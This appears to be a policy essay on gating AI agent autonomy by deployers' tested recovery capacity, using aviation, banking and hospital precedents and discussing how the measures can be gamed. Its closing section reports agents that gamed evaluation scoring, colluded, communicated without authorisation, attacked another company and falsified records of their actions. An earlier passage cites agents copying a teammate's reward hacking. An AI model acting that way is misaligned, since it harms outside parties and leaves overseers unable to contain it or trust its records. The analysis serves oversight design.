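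The FAA approves the aircraft and the airline separately. The manufacturer must show that a particular combination of airframe and engine is reliable enough. The airline must show that it can maintain the aircraft, train crews and dispatch flights with usable diversion airports. It must also fly validation flights. Under the 1988 guidance, an airline normally needed a year's experience with the aircraft before it could use the 120-minute limit, and another year at that limit before moving to 180 minutes.

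The required engine reliability rises with the permitted distance. Let $\lambda$ be the rate at which an engine shuts down in flight, per hour, and $T$ the diversion time in hours. If the two engines fail independently, the rate at which one shuts down and the other then fails before landing is about:

$$q \approx 2\lambda \times \lambda T = 2\lambda^2 T$$

For 120-minute diversions, the FAA's benchmark for the worldwide fleet is at most 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours, which gives $q = 1 \times 10^{-8}$ per flight hour. For 180-minute diversions, it is at most 0.02, which gives $q = 2.4 \times 10^{-9}$. The permitted diversion is 50% longer, but the calculated risk is about a quarter as high.

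The calculation fails if one cause can stop both engines. In 1983, mechanics left oil seals off all three engines of an Eastern Air Lines jet. The crew had to shut one engine down, then lost the other two before they could restart the first. ETOPS rules now restrict having the same mechanic do the same work on both engines during one maintenance visit. For the same reason, a deployer that already keeps its backups out of its agent's reach could also have different people maintain the agent and the backups.

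The FAA can also shorten the limit. In 2018 it cut the allowed diversion time for Boeing 787s with certain Rolls-Royce engines from as much as 330 minutes to 140. If one engine failed, the other would have to run harder for the rest of the flight, which could damage its compressor blades. Airlines could still fly the aircraft on routes closer to airports.

### How the regimes compare

| Regime | Was recovery tested or only planned? | Could the gate be reversed? | Did it replace a safety standard? |
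|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution plans | Mostly planned | Yes, Wells Fargo's limits lasted four months | No, capital and liquidity rules still applied |
| Market access | The broker tested its own limits, but not repair | Yes, but mainly by enforcement after a breach | No, other securities rules still applied |
| Deepwater drilling | Mostly planned, with some later equipment drills | Partly, through permits for individual wells | No, it accompanied a new drilling safety rule |
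| Shoreham | Tested in staged exercises | In law, but the company had already built the plant | No, reactor safety rules still applied |
| Twin-engine flights | Tested through validation flights and service experience | Yes, in either direction | No, longer diversions required more reliable engines |

All five regimes kept their safety standards for the technology. ETOPS follows almost the same rule as the formula $P = \min(C, S, R)$. If the FAA has approved an aircraft for 180 minutes and an airline for 120, the airline may plan for only 120. Separate approvals would suit agents too. Many deployers could share one assessment of the product, and each deployer would also be assessed individually.

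The weak evidence in some of these regimes is excusable because regulators cannot bankrupt Wells Fargo to test its plan or start a blowout to test a capping stack. Most deployers can rehearse recovery on a copy of their database, so they have little reason to offer a written plan instead, except for harms they cannot stage safely.

Regulators must also be able to withhold permission without causing too much disruption. They could limit Wells Fargo's acquisitions, and the FAA could shorten a diversion time, without ending services that people depended on. The NRC, by contrast, had to deal with a power station that was already built. A deployer can usually go back to having people approve its agent's actions, but if it has already dismissed those people, its regulator or its own managers may be unable to withhold permission without serious disruption.

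The drilling permits offer a practical way to define what a deployer must be ready for. An authority could set a common method for calculating the worst case, and each deployer could apply it to its own systems. For an agent, the worst case would have to cover everything it can reach, not only its assigned job.

Aviation's statistical evidence will be harder to reproduce for AI agents. Even with no shutdowns, it takes about 150,000 engine hours ($3 / 0.00002$) to show with 95% confidence that the shutdown rate is below 0.02 per 1,000 engine hours. Twenty twin-engine aircraft, each flying 4,000 hours a year, collect that in less than a year. An agent's model may change twice in that time, while the engines stay much the same. Boeing's 777 is a more useful precedent because the FAA approved it for 180 minutes when it entered service in 1995, based on an intensive test programme instead of years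 of airline experience.

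## Turning the measures into permissions, and how they could be gamed

The FAA uses evidence about an aircraft and an airline to decide how many minutes from the nearest airport the aircraft may fly. A deployer needs a similar way to convert drill results into a level of autonomy, and has to expect that people will want a higher level than the results justify.

### A gate for one retailer

Suppose an online retailer runs an agent that edits product descriptions, issues refunds, merges duplicate customer records and writes to customers. As in the earlier example of two firms, a person approves each action at level 1 and reviews the agent's work daily at level 2, and the agent works alone at level 3. The retailer decides that no single failure may leave it or its customers with more than £500 of loss that it cannot repair.

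Each class of action does harm at a different speed, so each needs its own thresholds. To be safe, the retailer assumes that every action in a failure is wrong. At ten refunds a minute and £40 each, the retailer loses £400 a minute, or £2,000 in five minutes. To keep the unrepaired loss within £500, it must be able to recover 75% of the money.

The agent merges records in one batch of 5,000 an hour, and rebuilding each damaged record would take £4 of staff time. A bad batch therefore does £20,000 of damage at once, and the retailer must be able to restore 97.5% of the records. Containment only has to be fast enough to stop the next batch. Descriptions are the least urgent, since a bad edit costs £5 to correct and the agent makes 20 edits a minute.

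These are the retailer's requirements for level 2:

| Class of action | Limit on the agent | Longest containment time | Lowest reversal coverage | Oldest acceptable drill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing descriptions | 20 a minute | 50 minutes | 90% | 6 months |
| Issuing refunds | 10 a minute | 5 minutes | 75% | 3 months |
| Merging records | One batch of 5,000 an hour | Under 60 minutes | 97.5% | 3 months |
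| Writing to customers | Stays at level 1 | – | – | – |

Messages stay at level 1 because nobody can unsend them. The age limits for drills are based on a judgement about how quickly the retailer's staff and systems change, not a formula.

For level 3, the retailer halves the acceptable loss to £250, so it must contain a refund failure within two and a half minutes. Because nobody reviews the agent's work daily at that level, the drill has to start with errors that set off no obvious alarm. The gate sets only the recovery limit, $R$, and the agent's competence or the stakes may still keep the agent at a lower level.

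Some published designs already set permissions by class of action. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) lets agents that manage computing clusters read freely everywhere, but requires approval for changes to live systems and blocks deletions there. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lets an agent take reversible actions within a budget. It requires every tool with a reversible effect to come with a named compensating action, so software can start the rollback without waiting for a person. The retailer's gate adds a test of how well those rollbacks work.

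#### Promotion, demotion and retesting

The retailer promotes one class of action at a time, by one level. The class must meet all three thresholds in two consecutive drills, and someone outside the team that runs the agent must choose the scenarios. A named manager then approves the change.

Software drops a class to level 1 without anyone's approval as soon as its last drill is too old, a drill or real failure misses a threshold, or the retailer cannot establish one of the figures. *Making Agents More Consistent* (2026) proposes the same asymmetry, requiring a person to authorise every increase in autonomy but not reductions. Promotion needs more caution because a mistake could cause irreparable harm, whereas a mistaken demotion creates some extra work.

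Suppose the latest refund drill took four minutes and recovered 80% of the money, which qualifies refunds for level 2. If the retailer then goes more than three months without another drill, refunds return to level 1, even if nothing has gone wrong.

A change to the set-up also suspends the classes it affects until the retailer has retested the relevant part of the recovery. A new model affects every class, a new payment provider affects only refunds, and a new backup system affects descriptions and records.

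Demoting an agent creates work for the people who must check its actions. If checking a refund takes 30 seconds, ten refunds a minute will occupy five people. A retailer with only two available would have to slow the agent to four a minute. *Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) proposes that human review should count as a safeguard only while a qualified reviewer can finish it in time. Otherwise the system should wait or stop, and never approve the action by default.

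The retailer will find little outside evidence to help it set the level 3 thresholds. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* reports comparatively strong evidence for agents that read and diagnose but much less complete evidence for agents that change systems or run continuously.

### Minimum thresholds or a weighted score

A simpler-looking gate would combine the three measures into one score. Suppose containment and coverage each carry 40% of the weight, the age of the last drill carries 20%, and the pass mark is 60. For merging records, containment scores 100 if it is instant and 0 if it takes an hour. Coverage scores its own percentage, and a drill scores 100 on the day it happens and 0 after 90 days. Two retailers could then have these results:

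| | First retailer | Second retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Containment time | 3 minutes (95 points) | 45 minutes (25 points) |
| Reversal coverage | 20% (20 points) | 98% (98 points) |
| Age of last drill | 9 days (90 points) | 45 days (50 points) |
| **Weighted score** | **64, passes** | **59.2, fails** |
| Unrepaired loss from one bad batch | £16,000 | £400 |

The first retailer passes because its fast containment makes up for its missing backups, but stopping the agent in three minutes doesn't restore a batch it has already damaged. If each measure had its own minimum, the first retailer would fail on coverage and the second would pass.

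Raising the pass mark is a poor fix, because almost nobody would pass if it were high enough to exclude everyone below the minimum coverage of 97.5%. A retailer with full points for containment and drills would score 99 at that minimum, so the pass mark would have to be 99.

Zabolotnii compared a weighted score with separate gates on 174 constructed cases in which a coding agent proposed to write a file. With the example weights and threshold, the score let through 56 of the 63 actions that should have been blocked and all 24 that should have been sent for review. After Zabolotnii tuned the score in hindsight, it matched the separate gates in every case.

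The tuning worked because it removed the trade-off. Suppose each warning is either on or off, and each one appears alone in at least one case. Zabolotnii proves that a score and a set of gates then agree on every case only if the blocking threshold is no higher than the smallest weight. At such a threshold, any single warning is enough to block, as with separate gates.

Separate gates can still miss faults. On 124 further cases, written by another company's model without access to the rules, the gates let through 35 of the 79 planted faults, and so did the tuned score. No rule for combining checks can catch a fault that none of the checks covers. The retailer's gate, for example, doesn't check whether the agent has leaked customers' addresses.

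#### When a trade-off is reasonable

Separate minimums also rule out some safe combinations. If the retailer could contain a refund failure in one minute, it would lose £400, which is within its limit even if it recovered nothing. The retailer would still fail the gate for level 2 because its coverage is below 75%.

For a steady stream of small losses, the retailer could reasonably replace the two minimums with one limit on unrepaired loss. The reason to keep both is that the containment time measured in drills may be wrong. If containment actually took ten minutes, a retailer with no reversal would lose £4,000, while one with 75% reversal coverage would lose £1,000.

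*Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) builds a trade-off into its test for agents that repair computer systems. An action's rollback confidence is:

$$RC = 1 - \frac{B}{B_{\max}}(1 - r)$$

$B$ is how much of the system the action could affect, $B_{\max}$ is the largest $B$ among the actions being considered, and $r$ is how easily someone can reverse the action. Restarting a service has an $r$ of 0.10. If a restart affects ten services and no other option affects more, its confidence is 0.10. If somebody adds an option that would affect 100 services, the restart's confidence rises to 0.91, although the restart is no safer. A gate needs fixed limits, because a relative limit can change when the list of options does.

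*The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) includes an index of how well companies govern their agents. The weakest of four areas gets most of the weight, so strength in the others can make up for only a little.

### Error budgets

Software teams already use a rule that tightens automatically after too many failures. A team sets a service level objective, such as 99.9% of requests succeeding, and the remaining 0.1% is its error budget. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018), a template from Google, allows a service that receives a million requests in four weeks to fail 1,000 of them. If it fails more, the team halts all changes and releases, except security fixes and the most urgent repairs, until the service is back within its objective. If one incident uses more than 20% of the budget, the team must review it and commit to at least one top-priority fix.

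The service keeps running during the halt, but the team may not change it. Thurgood stresses that the halt gives the team permission to work on reliability instead of new features, and is not a punishment.

Telukunta and colleagues propose extending error budgets to the quality of agents' decisions, with autonomy widening or narrowing according to how much budget remains. The retailer could allow £2,000 of unrepaired loss every four weeks. Failures of £100 would each fall within its £500 limit per failure, but the twentieth in that period would use up the budget and return the agent to level 1. The budget therefore limits the total loss from repeated small failures, which a per-failure limit alone would not.

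An error budget counts only failures that have happened. An agent that has never failed has its whole budget left, even if its deployer has no backups, so the budget cannot replace drills.

The policy also leaves room for discretion. Google Cloud describes an outage that used 70% of a 30-day error budget and, together with background errors, pushed the service over its limit. If the engineers judge such a problem rare or adequately addressed, they can treat the service as back within its objective. The policy deliberately favours development speed, which may suit a service whose failures are mostly an inconvenience. In a recovery condition, however, the same discretion would let managers restore an agent's autonomy without another drill.

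### How a deployer could game the measures

In the 1980s the UK government tried to control inflation by setting targets for the money supply, and failed. The economist Charles Goodhart concluded that a pattern in past data tends to break down once a government relies on it to control something. In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, Bevan and Hood (2006) explain that this principle, Goodhart's law, holds because people change their conduct when they know that others will use their data to control them. A company that does well in a recovery drill today is probably good at recovering, but once drills determine permissions, companies may learn to do well in them without being able to recover from real failures.

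Containment time is the easiest figure to improve, because a deployer can start the clock when it detects a fault rather than when the fault begins. Suppose a refund fault runs unnoticed for 40 minutes and staff contain it four minutes after the alert. The retailer reports a containment time of four minutes, which is within its limit, and an unrepaired loss of £400, but the true figures are 44 minutes and £4,400.

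Coverage rises when a deployer leaves irreversible actions out of the total. In the earlier example, removing the 20 payments would raise it from about 9% to 100%. Leaving them out is legitimate if a person reviews each payment before approving it, but not if that person approves 200 an hour without reading them. An auditor could check this by adding some obviously wrong payments to the queue, with a block that stops them from going through.

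Staff can also rehearse a known drill until they are quick at it, and the company can put its best engineer on duty that day. The result is accurate, but only for unusual conditions.

A deployer can avoid a loss limit by splitting one deployment into several. If the retailer divides its refund agent into ten, each with a £500 limit, a fault in the shared model could leave £5,000 unrepaired. A new deployment also starts with no failed drills on its record, so the retailer could retire an agent that had failed and register it again under another name. To prevent both, the limit and the record should cover all agents that share a model, credentials or data.

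Finally, a deployer may not report its incidents, or may not look for them. If two companies each have ten failures, one that notices nine will appear to have three times as many as one that notices three. A gate that demoted the agent after every incident would make underreporting worse. The retailer's gate demotes the agent only when the response to a failure misses a threshold, so the retailer can report a well-handled failure without penalty, and that failure can count as evidence of recovery.

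Deployers may also deliberately recover more slowly than they could. If a regulator bases next year's limits on this year's results, a company that recovers very quickly will face stricter limits. Bevan and Hood quote a remark that a wise Soviet factory director exceeded the plan by 5% but never by 25%.

When agents report on their own recovery, dishonesty could spread between them. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found that 94% of AI agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat on a programming task went on to cheat.

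### What banks did with their own risk models

In 2007, new international rules known as Basel II let banks use their own risk estimates to calculate how much capital (shareholder funding that absorbs losses) they needed. The lower a bank's estimate of a borrower's chance of default, the less capital it had to hold against the loan. A deployer that calculates its own reversal coverage would be in a similar position.

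In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) used German loan records to test whether this affected the estimates. Supervisors approved the banks' models one portfolio at a time, so for several years the same bank had some loans under the new rules and some not yet moved to them. The researchers could therefore compare two banks' estimates for the same borrower in the same year. Both banks estimated the chance of default within the next year, but only one bank's estimate determined how much capital it had to hold.

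The estimate was 22–29% lower where it determined capital, which reduced the capital requirement for a typical borrower by 12.5–17.5%. Behn and colleagues also calculated that banks would have needed €34.7 billion more capital, an increase of 76%, if they had used actual default rates for all their loans under the new rules.

The banks seem to have known these loans were risky, because they charged higher interest on them. The underestimates were also worse at banks with less capital to spare, and under the version of the rules that gave banks more discretion.

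When an existing loan moved to the new rules, its estimate did not change significantly, so staff do not seem to have simply marked down old estimates. But estimates for loans issued after the reform were less accurate than those for loans issued before it. Behn and colleagues think the incentive affected how well the models worked, and compare this to Goodhart's law. They accept that other interpretations are possible, and loan records cannot establish what anyone intended.

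Supervisors had examined and approved these models first, which is worrying for a recovery condition. Coverage is more exposed to this problem than containment time because it depends on many estimates of harm, and a deployer could skew each one slightly without stating anything false.

### What English hospitals did with their targets

From 2001, the English health service rated each hospital trust yearly from zero to three stars, based largely on waiting times, and soon extended the ratings to ambulance trusts. Managers of zero-star trusts could lose their jobs. Three-star trusts received "earned autonomy", which makes the scheme unusually similar to a recovery condition.

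Bevan and Hood collected evidence of gaming from inspections, surveys and official inquiries. Several of the practices have an obvious equivalent for agents:

| What happened in England | Equivalent for an agent |
|---|---|
| In a third of ambulance trusts, staff had "corrected" response times to under the eight-minute target, and the rules were unclear about when the clock started | Starting the containment clock at the alert |
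| Ambulance trusts put anything from under 10% to over 50% of emergency calls in the category the target covered | Choosing which actions count towards coverage |
| Hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations during the measurement period | Preparing for an announced drill |
| Patients waited in ambulances outside until the hospital was confident of seeing them within four hours | Delaying the official start of an incident |
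| One hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, and 25 patients lost their vision over two years | Neglecting harm that the measures leave out |

According to official figures for 2002–03, 139 of 158 hospital trusts saw 90% of emergency patients within four hours, but only 69% of patients in an independent survey said they had been seen that quickly. Spot checks of waiting-time data at 41 trusts found reporting errors at 19 and deliberate misreporting at three, so many of the errors may have been unintentional. Nobody audited the figures systematically, and Bevan and Hood could not estimate how much of the reported improvement was real.

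Some of the reported improvement was probably real. The share of emergency patients who spent more than four hours in the department fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004, and the National Audit Office found evidence that patients were more satisfied. Bevan and Hamblin (2009), in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, compared the four countries of the UK, which all had the same eight-minute target. England was the only one to include the target in published ratings and the only one to meet it, while the others missed by large margins. The altered response times account for some of England's lead, but the comparison still suggests that measures with consequences change behaviour in useful ways as well as harmful ones. A recovery condition would probably make deployers better at recovering, though by less than their reports would suggest.

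### Remedies

#### Unannounced scenarios

Bevan and Hood recommend some randomness in monitoring and compare it to speed cameras, where drivers may know the locations but not which cameras are switched on. Similarly, a deployer could know the thresholds and the general kinds of failure, but not the date of the drill or what would go wrong. That would be fair to deployers and make a rehearsed performance less useful.

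The main cost of unannounced drills is staff time. If a drill occupies ten people for three hours at £50 an hour each, quarterly drills for each of three classes of action cost £18,000 a year. The drills also interrupt other work, and somebody has to keep writing new scenarios because staff will talk about the old ones. Unannounced drills still miss failures that nobody has imagined, and they don't reveal incidents that a deployer has hidden.

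#### Measures weighted by harm

Weighting by harm stops a deployer from raising its coverage with thousands of trivial edits. But it creates more figures to argue about, and the German banks' estimates were worst where the banks had the most discretion. An insurer or regulator could remove much of that discretion by publishing standard weights, such as a fixed sum for each leaked address. Standard weights would be crude, because a leaked address is a nuisance for most people but dangerous for someone hiding from a violent partner.

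Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2025) favour simpler rules for banks, such as leverage ratios, which compare a bank's capital with its total size without using the bank's own estimates of risk. The equivalent for an agent would be a cap on the total value it can affect without approval, whatever its deployer's coverage. The cap would restrict some deployers that could repair more damage than it allows for, but nobody could raise it by adjusting an estimate.

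#### Random audits

An audit deters cheating only if the expected penalty exceeds the gain. Let $g$ be what a deployer gains by cheating, $q$ the chance of an audit, $d$ the chance that the audit uncovers the cheating, and $F$ the penalty. Cheating does not pay if:

$$q \times d \times F > g$$

Suppose a false coverage figure saves a company £50,000 a year in approval work. If auditors visit one deployer in ten each year and detect 60% of the cheating at those they visit, the penalty has to exceed about £833,000 to deter it. A small company could not pay that, so the auditors would have to visit more often, or the penalty would have to include a long loss of autonomy.

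Auditors should also question people the deployer does not control. The survey of patients revealed a gap in the hospital figures, and a survey of the retailer's customers could reveal one in its refund figures. Visits also help because staff talk to inspectors. Bevan and Hood cite research on nursing homes in the US and Australia that found inspectors rarely left without a useful tip from an employee.

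Some evidence suggests that inspections find serious faults. In *Severity over quantity*, Beyer and Kund studied 267 inspections of banks' risk models between 2014 and 2020 that led European supervisors to impose higher capital requirements until the bank fixed a fault. The extra capital came to tens of billions of euros, while the European Central Bank's fines and other sanctions up to the end of 2020 totalled €44.3 million. The severity of the faults, not their number, explained the extra capital. The most serious faults mostly concerned how banks handled data, which suggests that an auditor of agents should start with the logs.

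But banks had usually requested these inspections themselves, to get a new or changed model approved. The sample also includes only inspections that led to a restriction, so it cannot show whether random visits deter cheating. Beyer and Kund also point out that many banks prefer to add a safety margin to their estimates out of caution. Even with audits, a deployer can let its recovery capacity decline between visits.

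#### Backtesting

Backtesting compares forecasts with what later happened. Each day, a bank that uses its own model for trading risk states a loss that it expects to exceed on only 1% of days. A day with a larger loss is an exception. Over 250 trading days an accurate model should produce two or three. Under the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, the number of exceptions in the past year puts the bank in one of three zones, each with a multiplier that raises its capital requirement. The last column adapts the zones to the retailer:

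| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Basel multiplier | Possible response for an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0–4 | 1.50 | Keep its autonomy |
| Amber | 5–9 | 1.70 to 1.92, rising with each exception | Lower the limit on its actions in steps |
| Red | 10 or more | 2.00, and the supervisor may ban the model | Return to level 1 |

A single trading desk with more than 12 such exceptions in a year automatically loses permission to use its own model and must switch to a standard formula. To regain permission, it needs a clean enough record over the past 12 months and a good result in a separate test of the model.

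The amber zone exists because no single cut-off works well. According to the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*, a rule that rejected every model with five or more exceptions would reject 10.8% of accurate models and accept 43.9% of models whose true exception rate was 2%, twice the intended 1%.

The retailer could forecast the daily cost of its agent's mistakes in the same way. Its forecasts of containment time would be harder to test because serious failures are rare. Suppose it has ten in a year and promises that only 5% will take longer to contain than forecast. A rule that demoted an agent after two overruns would wrongly demote the agents of about 9% of deployers that kept this promise. It would miss about 38% of deployers that overran their forecasts 20% of the time.

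A deployer could avoid exceptions by forecasting a very long containment time, so a cautious forecast needs to carry a disadvantage. Banks that forecast higher losses must hold more capital. The retailer's forecast could determine how fast its agent may work. If the retailer forecast ten minutes to contain a refund failure instead of five, the agent's limit would fall from ten refunds a minute to five.

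The Basel rules also count a day as an exception if the bank cannot produce the figures. A recovery condition should likewise count any failure whose start time the deployer cannot establish as an exception, because otherwise keeping poor logs would improve the deployer's record. Most of the work of backtesting is keeping the records this requires.

Backtesting works less well for an agent than for a trading desk, whose losses appear as soon as prices move. A wrong refund may stay hidden until a customer complains, so the retailer would have to revise its daily figures for weeks afterwards. The zones also count exceptions without regard to size, so a loss £1 over the forecast counts the same as one £1 million over it. A failure that happens once in ten years will probably not appear in a year's record, however much damage it would do.

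## Harm that recovery cannot undo

A failure too rare to appear in a deployer's records may cause harm that no backup or refund can repair. How much this weakens the argument for a recovery condition depends on the argument's assumptions.

### The argument in four premises

1. The harm an agent does depends on its deployment as well as its model.
2. When an agent fails, a deployer with more recovery capacity ends up with less harm.
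3. Deployers and auditors can measure recovery capacity well enough to base permissions on it.
4. Deployers will get better at recovering if this earns their agents more autonomy.

If all four premises are true, permitted autonomy should depend partly on demonstrated recovery capacity. They don't imply that recovery capacity should replace tests of the model or limits based on the stakes.

#### Harm depends on the deployment

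*How are AI agents used?* (2026), which uses data on 177,000 agent tools, attributes past incidents to agents that had tools for irreversible actions, such as sending emails and changing databases. An agent with only reasoning tools could deceive its user but could not act. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) takes the same view from safety engineering, where people judge a system's safety only in the context of its use.

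One objection is that the harm from some actions, such as helping someone make a weapon, hardly depends on the deployment. But the premise is only that deployment matters in many cases, and capability thresholds can cover the others.

#### Recovery reduces harm

In February 2026, Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, split the expected loss from a decision into three factors:

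$$E[\text{Loss}] = P(F) \times P(H \mid F, A) \times E[S \mid H]$$

$P(F)$ is the chance that the system fails, $P(H \mid F, A)$ is the chance that a failure causes harm at automation level $A$, and $E[S \mid H]$ is the average severity of that harm. In the paper's invented example, a lender's AI system handles 1,000 credit applications a month and fails on 3% of them, and each harmful failure costs $50,000. With little human oversight, 85% of failures cause harm and the lender loses $1,275,000 a month. If people review the larger approvals, 15% cause harm and the loss falls to $225,000. The review costs $100,000 a month, so the lender saves $950,000 a month overall.

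Kill switches and faster detection reduce the middle factor because they stop some failures before they do harm. Reversal reduces severity. If the lender could undo a share $u$ of the harm, review would prevent only $1,050,000 \times (1 - u)$ of unrepaired loss a month. Dropping the review would save the lender money only if that loss were less than $100,000, so in this example recovery can justify more autonomy only if it undoes more than about 90% of the harm.

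The formula assumes that automation does not affect how often the system fails. Srivastava and Sah describe several ways this could be wrong. A company might test a highly automated system more thoroughly, or the system might handle more decisions and meet more unusual cases. They suggest that heavy automation at Knight Capital may have discouraged testing before the new code went live. They also leave open whether companies tend to automate decisions with higher stakes, which would link automation to the severity of failures. If more autonomy makes failures more frequent, a deployer cannot assume that an agent's old error rate will hold once it has more autonomy, and has to test the agent's competence again at the new level.

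The factors can also get worse together. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, point out that an attack can make an agent more likely to act harmfully, widen what it can reach and suppress detection, all at once. Both are Federal Reserve economists writing in a personal capacity. They write the recoverable share of a harm as:

$$\psi = d \times m$$

Here $d$ is the chance of detecting the harm in time and $m$ is the chance of repairing it once detected. If a deployer's drills give $d = 0.9$ and $m = 0.8$, it can expect to repair 72% of the harm. If an attack cuts $d$ to 0.3, the unrepaired share rises from 28% to 76%. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, which uses illustrative numbers, expected harm was 2.1 times the product of the separate averages.

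Recovery still reduces the harm in both cases, so the premise holds. But a deployer should use drills that include an attacker to set the agent's limits, as threat-led tests of banks do.

#### Deployers and auditors can measure recovery

Drills, logs and audits can measure recovery only roughly, and deployers can game the results. Detection is a harder problem, because nobody can time the containment of an unnoticed failure. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026) describes how Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation sessions after its models had accessed real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic found three incidents but missed a fourth, from January, because its review left out some sessions. It disclosed the fourth only in September.

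A recovery condition can allow for some of this by treating unknown figures as failures, as the retailer's gate does. Rough measurements are enough to tell a deployer with tested backups from one with none, but not to tell a four-minute containment time from a five-minute one.

#### The rule improves deployers' behaviour

English ambulance services became faster when their ratings depended on it, despite the gaming. But *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) gives a reason to expect some rules on deployers to make products less safe. In its model, a developer invests in a product's safety, a second company adapts the product and adds more safety, and the two share the revenue. If a weak minimum standard applies only to the second company, the developer can cut its investment and leave the second company to make up the difference.

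Suppose each unit of safety brings in £4, which the companies share equally, and each company's cost is the square of the units it adds:

| Rule | Developer adds | Second company adds | Total safety | Developer's profit | Second company's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | £3 | £3 |
| Second company must bring the total to 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | £3.60 | £0.36 |
| Developer must add 1.1, and the total must reach 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 2.2 | £3.19 | £3.19 |

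The weak rule makes the product less safe and eliminates most of the second company's profit. Setting standards for both companies makes the product safer and leaves both better off. These numbers are invented but follow the model's structure. Laufer and colleagues find the same effect across a wide range of settings, though they did not test it on real companies.

The objection would defeat a recovery condition that replaced requirements on models. It has less force against $P = \min(C, S, R)$, because a less reliable model lowers $C$ for every customer, and better recovery cannot make up for that. This protection works only if someone tests $C$ strictly.

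### Deaths, secrets and outsiders

If a hospital's agent orders a fatal dose of a drug and the patient dies, the hospital may stop the agent within a minute and compensate the family, but it cannot bring the patient back. Similarly, when a clinic's agent publishes a patient's records, taking the page down does not undo the disclosure. In both cases $m$ is zero, so $\psi$ is zero however quickly the deployer detects the mistake.

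Nagaraj and Lee contrast this with a bank's capital, which works because later money can make up for an earlier loss. They prove that if a company limits its tolerance for irreversible harm, it can bring the risk within that limit only by preventing the action, no matter how much detection or reversibility it has. They assume that human review cannot intercept the action, so the proof doesn't rule out approval beforehand as a form of prevention.

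Harm to outsiders may be repairable only by someone other than the deployer. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* sorts deployments by who governs the interacting agents: one organisation, several organisations that agree on shared rules, or nobody, as when agents meet on the open internet. In the second and third settings, failures can arise that no single organisation's controls can reach. A deployer should therefore count harm to an outsider as repairable only if whoever would repair it has agreed to do so and the two have tested the arrangement.

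#### No autonomy for irreversible actions

The main reply is that an agent should get no autonomy for an action that could do serious irreversible harm, however well its deployer can recover from failure. Waghmare and Sufi adopt this policy for the highest of their reversibility classes. In the formula, $R$ for such an action never exceeds the level at which a person approves each action.

This would probably affect few actions. At the rate in Anthropic's sample (0.8% of calls), an agent making 1,000 calls a day would need about eight approvals. An agent whose main job is to write to customers would need many more.

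Approval works only if people check what they approve. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Anthropic found that new users let its coding agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how they supervise the agent, not a loss of interest. Interrupting suits work that a person can correct afterwards, but it comes too late when the agent's mistake is irreversible, such as a fatal dose.

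Even careful approval lets some mistakes through. If an agent proposes 10,000 doses a year, 0.1% of them are dangerously wrong, and the reviewer misses one in 20 of those, a dangerous dose will reach a patient about once every two years. For harm this serious, the hospital may have to remove the agent's ability to place such orders, or show that the agent and the reviewer together are safer than its existing staff.

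#### Whether this brings capability limits back

A ban on an action applies equally to weak and strong models, so it is not itself a capability limit, but how well it can be enforced depends on the model's capability. Access controls that hold against one model may fail against a better one that finds a forgotten credential or a software flaw. Somebody therefore has to test what the model can do when a control blocks it.

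Because some harm is irreversible, a deployer's ability to recover can justify an agent's autonomy only when the deployer could repair the worst plausible result, or all but a small part of it. In other cases, limits on autonomy have to be based on the model's capability, the stakes and the strength of the controls.

### An agent that hinders its own containment

Most drills simulate a fault that does not resist. But in July 2026, OpenAI faced agents that were working around its restrictions when they attacked Hugging Face. Afterwards, it let two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, spend six days on its premises studying how the agents had behaved.

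METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that many of the agents had been trying to complete cybersecurity tasks that were accidentally impossible. They looked for ways to get a passing score anyway and organised joint projects to do it. The attack grew out of these projects, and its main purpose seems to have been to learn how the evaluation was scored. Agents joined it even though they knew it was outside their assigned tasks, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

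The agents also worked on falsifying the records of their own actions, which is particularly relevant to containment. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained false entries, all small in scale. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, adds in a summary under the same title that they did not see agents succeed in altering the original source of the transcripts. The agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

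According to Raftari, OpenAI connected suspicious activity on its own systems to the attack on 20 July, about ten days after the attack began. The agents had begun communicating without authorisation in May. OpenAI could shut down its agents, but Hugging Face had to secure its own systems, and the agents had already downloaded some of Hugging Face's private code.

The investigation mainly covered 7–13 July and did not examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. The investigators relied heavily on AI tools, which they describe as often unreliable, to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that the model mainly responsible was an internal prototype not intended for release. The incident shows that agents can behave this way, but not how often a released model would do so while issuing refunds.

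#### What ordinary drills can still establish

An ordinary drill with a scripted fault provides some relevant evidence. Staff who have practised revoking credentials will do it faster whatever caused the failure, and a backup that the agent cannot reach will survive deliberate as well as accidental deletion. But the drill provides almost no evidence about detection when the agent is altering its records, or about whether a shutdown will hold when other agents try to restore what staff have removed.

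A deployer could run a harder drill in an isolated copy of its systems by instructing the agent to avoid being stopped. A passing result would apply only to the model and instructions tested. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) expect that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

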